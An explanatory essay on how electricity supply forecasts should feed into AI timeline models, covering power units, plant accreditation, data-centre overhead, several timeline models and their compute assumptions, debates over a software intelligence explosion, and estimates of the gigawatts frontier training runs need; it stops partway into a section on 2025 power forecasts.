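# How energy supply forecasts should enter AI scaling timelines

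## Basic terms for power, computing and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Most models behind such forecasts assume that the computing power available to AI companies will keep growing along a given path. Computers run on electricity, so these models also assume that power plants and grids can supply enough of it for that growth, an assumption the modeller may never have examined.

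Suppose a model of this kind predicts that AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers in 2030, and its computing path requires 100 gigawatts (GW) of electricity for American AI data centres by then. That figure is realistic. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reaches it by extending the present trend to the end of the decade. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Someone then has to judge whether the 100 GW will be available.

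Anyone using a gigawatt figure first has to know what it measures. A power company, a grid operator, a data-centre builder and a chip maker can each give a different figure for the same project. These figures can differ by a factor of two, or by more than ten where the electricity comes from solar panels.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A 10-watt light bulb uses 10 watt-hours of energy in one hour and 20 in two, while its power stays at 10 watts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours.

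A 100-megawatt plant running at full capacity for a year produces 876,000 megawatt-hours, according to a worked example in *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, a page from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Ten such plants make a gigawatt (GW), so one gigawatt sustained for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Readers need this conversion frequently because demand forecasters often publish terawatt-hours per year, while builders use gigawatts. In a 2024 study of the limits on AI scaling, Epoch AI cited a Goldman Sachs projection that data centres would use 400 TWh in 2030, an average of about 46 GW. The grid also has to meet peak demand, which is higher than the average.

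### What a power plant's rating is worth

A plant's nameplate capacity is the maximum output its manufacturer rates it for. Few plants run at that level all year. Nuclear reactors cut their output to refuel every 18 to 24 months, most oil-fired plants run only when demand is very high, and solar panels produce nothing at night. IEEE's *Capacity factor* defines a plant's capacity factor as the energy it produced over some period divided by the energy it would have produced at full rated output throughout.

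American power plants had about 1,200 GW of capacity in 2023 but produced 477 GW on average, or about 40% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nuclear plants made up 8% of that capacity but supplied 18% of the electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. How much electricity "50 GW of new capacity" will supply therefore depends heavily on the type of plant.

A plant's accredited capacity is how much of its capacity grid operators can count on in the hours when supply is closest to running short, rather than on average over the year. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, including the large cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia, sets a percentage for each type of plant. According to Power Magazine, these percentages convert installed capacity into the capacity PJM counts in its auctions. The ratings in the table come from PJM's *ELCC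 Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* (ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability), and the last column is calculated by division.

| Type of plant | Accredited share of nameplate | Nameplate GW needed for 1 accredited GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 1.04 |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 75% | 1.3 |
| Gas, combustion turbine | 59% | 1.7 |
| Battery storage, 4-hour | 57% | 1.8 |
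| Onshore wind | 37% | 2.7 |
| Solar, sun-tracking | 7% | 14 |

Solar gets a low rating because much of PJM's risk falls in winter, when demand can be high while it is dark. Data centres add to this winter risk. A PJM official told Power Magazine that their round-the-clock demand brings the winter peak closer to the summer one. Gas ratings are also lower than one might expect. An ordinary combustion turbine is rated at 59% and one that can also burn oil at 76%, which suggests that the rating depends on the fuel supply as well as the machine.

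These ratings apply to one region and one auction, and PJM revises them, so solar's 7% can differ elsewhere or in later auctions. Behind-the-meter power is generated at the data centre's own site, on its side of the grid connection. A company that builds it can plan around its own needs instead of PJM's, but still has to work out what will be running at the worst hour.

### What a data centre draws

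Facility power is all the power a data centre draws, and the chips account for well under half of it. Epoch AI estimates the total for a modern AI site from the power drawn by its graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most of the calculating. Including the rest of each server multiplies that figure by 1.53, network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by another 1.4 at peak operation. The combined factor is 2.44, so 100 megawatts of GPUs need 244 megawatts of supply. The estimate rests largely on the specifications of one Nvidia system, and real sites vary, most of all in their cooling.

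"A one-gigawatt data centre" can therefore mean quite different buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a database of large AI sites, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The figures differ only because the same cost is divided by different measures of power. One gigawatt of facility power would supply around a million American homes.

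Data centres also have something like a capacity factor. Dominion, the largest electricity supplier in Northern Virginia, has said its data-centre customers draw 60% of their capacity on average. Experts whom Epoch AI consulted for its 2024 study put the usual figure at 40–50%.

Epoch AI's estimate of AI's total power demand in 2025, about 30 GW, is a capacity figure, and actual use may be a good deal lower. Epoch AI added up the rated power of every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold, then added an allowance for everything around the chips.

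### Training compute and effective compute

Engineers measure a chip's speed in arithmetic operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train one model. Ostrovsky puts the training compute of recent leading models at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, that many would take about 400 million years.

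More computing has tended to produce more capable models. A model learns by adjusting a huge set of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, and more computing allows a larger set, more data, or both. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed a significant part of AI's improvement to the growth of computing. The link is only a tendency, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models until GPT-5, which did not follow that pattern.

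The final training run, which produces the released model, is only one use of an AI company's chips. Before that run, the company uses chips for experiments: smaller-scale trials, generating artificial training data, and training models it never releases. Afterwards, it uses them for inference, which means running the finished model for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

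Epoch AI has also estimated that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the final training run takes a tenth of research spending, although the first estimate covers power across the industry and the second covers spending at three companies. Either estimate implies that most of the electricity is used for work other than the run that a training-compute figure describes. That electricity still matters for timelines, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments.

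Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If new methods let a company train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26 of effective compute, with no extra electricity for the run. The multiplier is hard to measure. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists how to measure algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. The other is how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can take over.

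### What a timeline model predicts

A timeline model uses assumptions about the inputs to AI progress to estimate when a milestone will be reached, usually as a range of years with probabilities attached. The milestone must be defined precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would let its programmers go rather than give up the AI, if it had to choose.

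In their model, the milestone arrives in the year when effective compute reaches a set level. One way to choose that level is from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In models like this, the growth of computing is commonly an exogenous input, meaning that the author supplies it and the model does not calculate it. Electricity affects the forecast through that input, often without being mentioned.

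The 2030 date in the opening example is an illustration, and some forecasters expect major milestones sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Which energy forecast matters depends on how far off the date is, because every project has a lead time, the time between deciding to build something and having it work at full scale. A 2027 date depends mostly on data centres that already exist or are under construction, while a 2035 date depends partly on power plants that nobody has ordered.

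### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

Many arguments about bad energy forecasts are about documents that their publishers never meant as forecasts. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not its author believes them. A target is what somebody wants or has promised.

Disputes about energy forecasts usually centre on the *World Energy Outlook*, published yearly by the International Energy Agency (IEA). It contains several scenarios, and IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of them is a forecast. The agency had already written in the questions and answers for IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast".

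Some of the agency's scenarios are exploratory, meaning they aren't designed to reach a particular outcome. The Current Policies Scenario counts only measures that governments have already enacted, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds firm plans that are not yet law. For example, under Japan's fuel standard, new cars reach about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030 in both scenarios. Fuel use then stays at that level in the Current Policies Scenario but falls to around 3 litres by 2050 in the Stated Policies Scenario. The agency need not consider either path more likely.

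Other scenarios are normative, meaning that the modellers fix an outcome and work backwards to what it would take. One example is the net-zero scenario, which starts from a 1.5°C limit on warming by 2100. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, lists it among the three main scenarios in this year's Outlook. A target differs from such a scenario because it need not come with a path. For example, Evans mentions the electrification target of "35% by 2035", which November's UN climate talks failed to adopt.

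Critics often ignore these labels. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which disputes the agency's outlook for oil, calls the scenarios "forecasts" and objects that all the 2024 scenarios assumed countries would meet various energy-transition goals. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke accepts that scenarios are not forecasts but argues that they must be somewhat plausible to be useful in practice. The agency is right that it published scenarios, but a modeller who copies a scenario's path into a timeline model and reads off a date has turned it into a forecast, so it becomes fair to judge the path by its record against events. The label still affects how to interpret an error. A path based on current policies can be wrong because governments passed new laws, which is different from misjudging the cost of solar panels.

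Announcements by AI companies are targets. A company that announces a multi-gigawatt campus is stating what it intends to build, so adding up announcements gives the total capacity that companies intend to build. Epoch AI also found while building its database that companies do not always make clear when each stage will open.

### From power to a date

The 2030 question now comes apart into a chain of five links: power built, power won by AI companies, computing, capability, date.

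The first link covers plants and wires, and how much of their nameplate capacity will be available when needed. The second covers who gets the electricity. AI companies compete for it with households, factories and ordinary data centres, and then with one another. Epoch AI's best guess in 2024 was that the largest company might hold 33% of the power capacity of American AI data centres and devote as much as 80% of that to a single training run. That is 26% of the total, or 26 GW if the total is 100 GW. But Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, for all purposes. A company with that share of the 100 GW that put 80% of it into one run would use 8–12 GW. The two shares do not contradict each other, because the first is a guess about the United States in 2030 and the second is an estimate for the world in 2025. However,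 the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of two or three.

The third link converts power into operations. The number of operations depends on how efficient the chips are, how busy the company keeps them and how long the run lasts. The fourth link converts training compute into effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, and then effective compute into ability. A company short of power can make up some of the loss with better algorithms. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. The date depends on how fast ability grows.

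Electricity delays AI progress only where it is the binding constraint, meaning the input in shortest supply, which sets how much computing capacity companies can build. If chips run out first, another 10 GW of power stations would not let them build more. AI progress can also increase the energy supply, which allows more computing and so more AI progress. This loop is called energy feedback, and it makes the power forecast depend on the AI timeline it is meant to help predict.

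## How timeline models turn computing growth into dates

The main timeline models use their projections of computing growth in quite different ways, and this affects how far a power shortage would move their predicted dates. Where energy appears in these models at all, it is one of several possible reasons for slower computing growth.

### Models that start from a training requirement

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute it would take to match the human brain. She combined this with a forecast of better algorithms and reached a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE later set the compute requirement in the same way. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, describes how both work.

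Each model divides the research that improves AI software and hardware into many tasks. The modeller estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. As effective compute grows over that range, AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and algorithms improve, which raises effective compute again. Companies need chips to train models, to run experiments and to run the AIs that do the research. The description doesn't mention electricity, but a shortage would slow all three.

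GATE also models the wider economy, including how much investment in AI is worthwhile. Its estimate for today is $25 trillion, which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI call dubious, partly because GATE barely accounts for construction time. An investment path based only on the payoff can require data centres that nobody could build or power in time.

With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Newer data on computing and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median settings give 2034. A retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. They were far off on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather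 than the 30% they had expected. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14 and 200% a year to a factor of 59,000. Both forecasts were therefore much more accurate on the inputs that determine electricity demand, spending and the price of computing, than on algorithmic progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's finding that time horizons on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project extends that trend, guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and uses the result to set the effective compute required. It then allows for changes in the trend. AI help with research could speed it up, and slower growth in inputs such as energy, chip production, investment and recruitment could slow it down. The leading company's computing and human workforce both follow paths set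 outside the model.

A comparison with their previous model, which was behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some idea of how much these paths affect the forecast dates. With Lifland's median settings, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors attribute about one of the five years to slower projected growth in computing and human labour, another to counting experimental computing as an input to software progress, two to expecting less help from AI before the milestone, and the last to assorted parameter changes.

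That first one-year shift is sometimes the only number available on how inputs affect dates, but it is a weak guide to the effect of power supply, because it combines computing with labour and reflects the gap between two particular paths. The one-year shift that came from experiments may be as relevant. In the earlier model, only labour drove software progress, so a shortage of chips would not have slowed a company's search for better algorithms.

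The forecasts for the Automated Coder have moved earlier twice since December 2025. The table gives the medians of the two authors who have forecast throughout.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Neither move came from a new view of computing supply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in time horizons and the performance of new coding agents. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the required effective compute, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. The computing path still dated from December, although Halstead, whose median was January 2029, had since come to expect more spending. The forecasts also have a long tail that the medians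 don't show. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070, and power forecasts for the 2030s matter most in that tail.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with eight, which makes it much easier to see what computing does. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

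f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first, S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks is like doubling the staff, and automating 90% is like multiplying it by ten. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly research responds to labour and to computing. A higher β means improvements get harder to find more quickly.

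The second equation gives f, the fraction of tasks automated. C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps f between 0 and 1, and v sets its steepness. The model therefore assumes that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, which is one of several assumptions Kwa deliberately made conservative.

Computing appears in both equations, so a shortage would slow the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing software research. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 computing grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, which together multiply effective compute by 13. Computing directly contributes 37% of that growth in logarithmic terms. At the middle of Kwa's ranges for α and ζ, doubling the chips speeds up software research by about 60%, and doubling the human staff by about 16%.

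Kwa assumes computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then falls gradually, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year afterward. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and v moved that date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. The analysis varied the parameters but kept a single path for computing, so it did not test how much the date depends on computing growth. Kwa says the balance between α and ζ has a small effect because labour and computing both grow quickly in the model, so progress continues whichever carries more weight. If power shortages held computing flat, that explanation would no longer apply.

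Kwa expects any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. He describes such a wall as something like growth in computing and human labour both slowing around 2030, with no breakthrough in model design and nothing new for companies to spend resources on. A power shortage would create only some of these conditions.

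### Time horizons in proportion to computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose a much stronger link between computing and dates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They argue that halving the growth rate of computing would also halve the growth rate of time horizons, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

The argument begins with two assumptions. First, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute. Training compute is C and the algorithmic multiplier is A (Kwa's S), so Y = F(A × C) for some function F. Second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental computing, E:

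A′ ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β means the same as in Kwa's model. There is no labour term, and its absence matters a great deal.

Take the first assumption and look at growth rates. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

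growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Now divide the second assumption by A. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental computing grows steadily, this ratio settles down only once its top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires β × growth of A = λ × growth of E. So in the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The authors estimate that, at computing's current growth rate, the approach to this state has a half-life of months, so they ignore the transition.

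If companies also keep dividing their research computing between training and experiments in roughly fixed shares, then C and E both grow at the rate of the total. Substituting gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research computing

This doesn't yet show proportionality, because γ could change as models get larger. The paper rules that out using historical data. Time horizons and computing both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and λ/β is a constant, so γ must have been constant over those years too. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for γ and a value of 0.95 for λ/β from other work, the whole multiplier is about 0.89, which means time horizons have grown almost as fast as computing.

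### The test and the projected delays

If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute for a fixed set of algorithms, with both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for every set of algorithms. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because each family comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

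One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line levelled off somewhat at the top. The larger Llama models had more parameters but no more training data, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute, and correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%. The paper doesn't treat the result as decisive, since it rests on two model families. The result would also fit any other theory in which γ is constant.

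One projection of a slowdown uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Growth in computing then slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend predicts. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

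The slowdown in this example is financial, but the equations would give the same delay if the cause were a lack of power. If γ itself declines at larger scales, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delays get longer. In the version with a declining γ, AI that completes week-long tasks is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

The proportion may no longer hold. The derivation requires constant growth, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, had sped up relative to a single trend since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, suggests that progress this fast may depend less on computing growth than people had thought. It also considers a temporary cause, that companies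 had recently expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success or failure at tasks, at a pace they could not sustain for long.

The missing labour term is a bigger problem. Leaving it out means assuming that experiments, and therefore chips, limit the search for better algorithms. The paper acknowledges that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix adds human staff to the second assumption, and halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Omitting human labour, which has been growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, therefore makes little difference. AI labour could grow far faster, because every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI labour proves a good substitute for experiments, the proportionality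 holds only until AI takes over the research, and a power shortage after that would cause much less delay than the equation implies.

### Longer lead times

Whitfill and colleagues took their slowdown from one company's spending plans. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a slowdown would come in any case, because larger projects take longer. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but the returns are too uncertain. They prefer to build, see what the new models earn, and then decide on the next round. Each round takes at least as long as the slowest thing that has to be built, as these estimates show:

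| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

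Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho put the date around 2035 because lead times lengthen. That growth is slightly less than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would explain under two years of the roughly five-year delay. The rest comes from longer waits accumulating from one round of investment to the next.

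By these estimates, chip factories have the longest wait at the largest scale, but that ranking depends on an optimistic assumption about power plants. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho used the low end because they expect demand from AI to overcome some of the usual obstacles. At six years, power would be the slowest item in the table. Edelman and Ho's slower path already includes some delay from power plants, so a modeller who adopts it should not subtract the full effect of a power shortage again.

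Edelman and Ho raise several doubts about their own argument. Better benchmarks might tell investors what a model is worth before it goes on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could fast-track projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes a year or two. They also say the effect might be 4 months per tenfold increase rather than 8, which is hard to reconcile with their headline figure of a year. Finally, the argument concerns a company's whole stock of chips, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share.

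### Whether software can advance without more computing

Power limits matter less if AI can improve itself on the chips it already has. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. If software improvements alone can sustain the loop, a power limit can delay its start but may do little to stop it afterwards. Otherwise, a power limit continues to slow progress even after AI has replaced every human researcher.

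Whether progress accelerates depends partly on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research and its effort doubles. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, progress can accelerate rapidly if research output then more than doubles, and gradually slows if output less than doubles. Past data can help estimate how much output grows when effort doubles, but computing grew along with research staff, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains.

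Experiments are the main objection. A million AI researchers with good ideas still need chips to test them. Economists express this with a parameter, ρ, for how well one input can replace another. Set today's research labour and computing both to 1, give them equal weight, and the pace of progress is:

(½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is below zero and labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero, so the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that is 32 times. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group where Davidson works, gives a similar ceiling of about 30 times today's pace.

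The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ. With the same equal weights, it is below 6 at ρ = −0.4 and about 100 at ρ = −0.15, which according to Kwa is the median estimate in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's own model has ρ = 0, which means no ceiling, while Whitfill and colleagues in effect give labour no weight. Much of the disagreement about how computing affects dates comes from this choice. Even the lower ceilings leave room for a great deal of progress, since at 30 times today's pace a year of software research would take 12 days.

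The formula also assumes that any number of researchers can work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that they can't. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, a training run is a long sequence of calculations, and extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much faster. Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid duplicating one another's work, which gets harder as their number grows.

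Trammell calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". The outcome depends on how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual models are right. If it falls behind research effort but still outpaces technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which will happen. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than humans, since copies can share their knowledge exactly, and they may develop better judgement about which experiments to run. He proposes giving growing teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

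Trammell's argument also affects how much power supply matters. If research is limited by steps that must happen in order, extra gigawatts would do little to speed it up, and losing some would slow it less than the Whitfill equation implies.

Some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. Some apparent software progress would then come from larger training runs, and would stop if those runs stopped growing. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but he thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their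 algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow relatively little in that time, so the measurements should count few gains from scale as software progress. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

In the AI Futures Model, progress after full automation can either speed up or slow down. For the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project simulated what would happen if only the AIs' research judgement improved, with no further gains from coding or computing. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. Some simulated intelligence explosions died out before AI far surpassed humans, and reaching that point took more computing. In those simulations, a power limit would matter for years after the first milestones.

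Nobody has good evidence on which outcome is more likely. In a November 2025 article summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Ho and Whitfill judged that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and called for experiments. Experts at a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did not agree on how fast or how far automated research would go. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that AI companies hold much of the relevant data internally.

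METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access to the company, although Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone has sped progress up 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

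When restricted to simulations that match the new figure, the AI Futures Model gives a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors now also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The acceleration METR measured happened while AI companies were still adding chips quickly, so it can't show how much of it would continue if the supply of chips, or of electricity to run them, stopped growing.

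## How much power frontier training runs need

Timeline models measure compute in operations or chips, while electricity forecasts are in gigawatts. Modellers have to convert one into the other to estimate how a power shortage would change a predicted date.

### From watts to operations

Four quantities multiplied together give the training compute of a run:

training compute = facility power × operations per second per watt × share of peak speed achieved × duration

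Watts here measure the whole facility's power draw, so "operations per second per watt" already accounts for cooling and other overhead. The share of peak speed is always below one because chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for one another.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, makes a convenient example. Meta trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but Epoch AI puts the demand at 1,700 watts per chip with servers, networking and cooling, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. At the 16-bit precision Meta used, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, which is 5.9 × 10^11 for each facility watt. The run lasted 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At full speed, the cluster would have done:

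27 million × 5.9 × 10^11 × 6.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations

The run actually took about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, gives 30–40% as the usual range. It also says the same run took 90 days, which would lower the average to 32%. So even for a well-documented run, the terms of the formula are uncertain by about a fifth.

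Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about ten times as much training compute as Llama. By EPRI's figures, its cluster had a peak capacity of 150 megawatts, 5.5 times Llama's, and the run may have lasted 120 days, 1.7 times as long. Those two factors account for nearly all of the increase, because xAI used the same model of chip. New generations of chips have recently arrived about every two years. In between, a company that wants a larger run has to use more power or train for longer.

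### The 2024 projection of 6 GW

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, a training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama's. If it used the same chips as Llama's in the same way for 72 days, the run would need 136 GW, more than all of American industry uses.

Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed. Chips would do 28% more operations per watt each year, a fourfold gain by 2030. Companies would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do about twice as many operations per second. Runs would also get 20% longer each year, making them three times as long by 2030. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times Llama's 27 MW is roughly 6 GW.

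A year later, EPRI and Epoch AI revised most of these assumptions:

| Factor | 2024 study | 2025 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | grows 4-fold a year | grows 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9) |
| Chip efficiency | improves 28% a year | improves 33% a year |
| 8-bit numbers | double efficiency by 2030 | double it in one case, add nothing in the other |
| Length of runs | grows 20% a year | grows 10–20% a year |

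The 33% is a compromise between two estimates. A study of 47 chips found that efficiency improved by 26% a year, while a smaller set of nine widely used AI chips improved by 40% a year. The smaller set is more relevant to leading companies, but its figure is much less certain. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That is an improvement of 27% a year, but it doesn't settle which estimate is better.

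DeepSeek and Nvidia have both trained models at least partly in 8-bit precision, although EPRI doubts that companies will get the full doubling in efficiency, since coarser numbers can make training work less well. By October 2025, the two efficiency gains together had reached three times the operations per facility watt of Llama's chips at 16 bits. This comparison uses specifications from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* for Nvidia's GB200 servers, which do about 1.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second for each facility watt. The 2024 projection assumes an eightfold gain by 2030. With GB200 servers, the same 2030 run would need about 15 GW instead of 6.

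The length of runs is the weakest of the three assumptions. It triples Llama's 72 days to 216, but many recent leading models took around 100. A company that trains for longer needs fewer chips at once, but it releases its model later, and its competitors have been releasing new ones every few months. Earlier research that EPRI cites also puts a theoretical limit of about 15 months on runs, because a longer run would lose to one that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished at the same time. If runs in 2030 still take 100 days, the power needed rises from 6 GW to 12 GW.

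### The 2025 forecast of 4 to 16 GW

The white paper works with growth rates instead of totals:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

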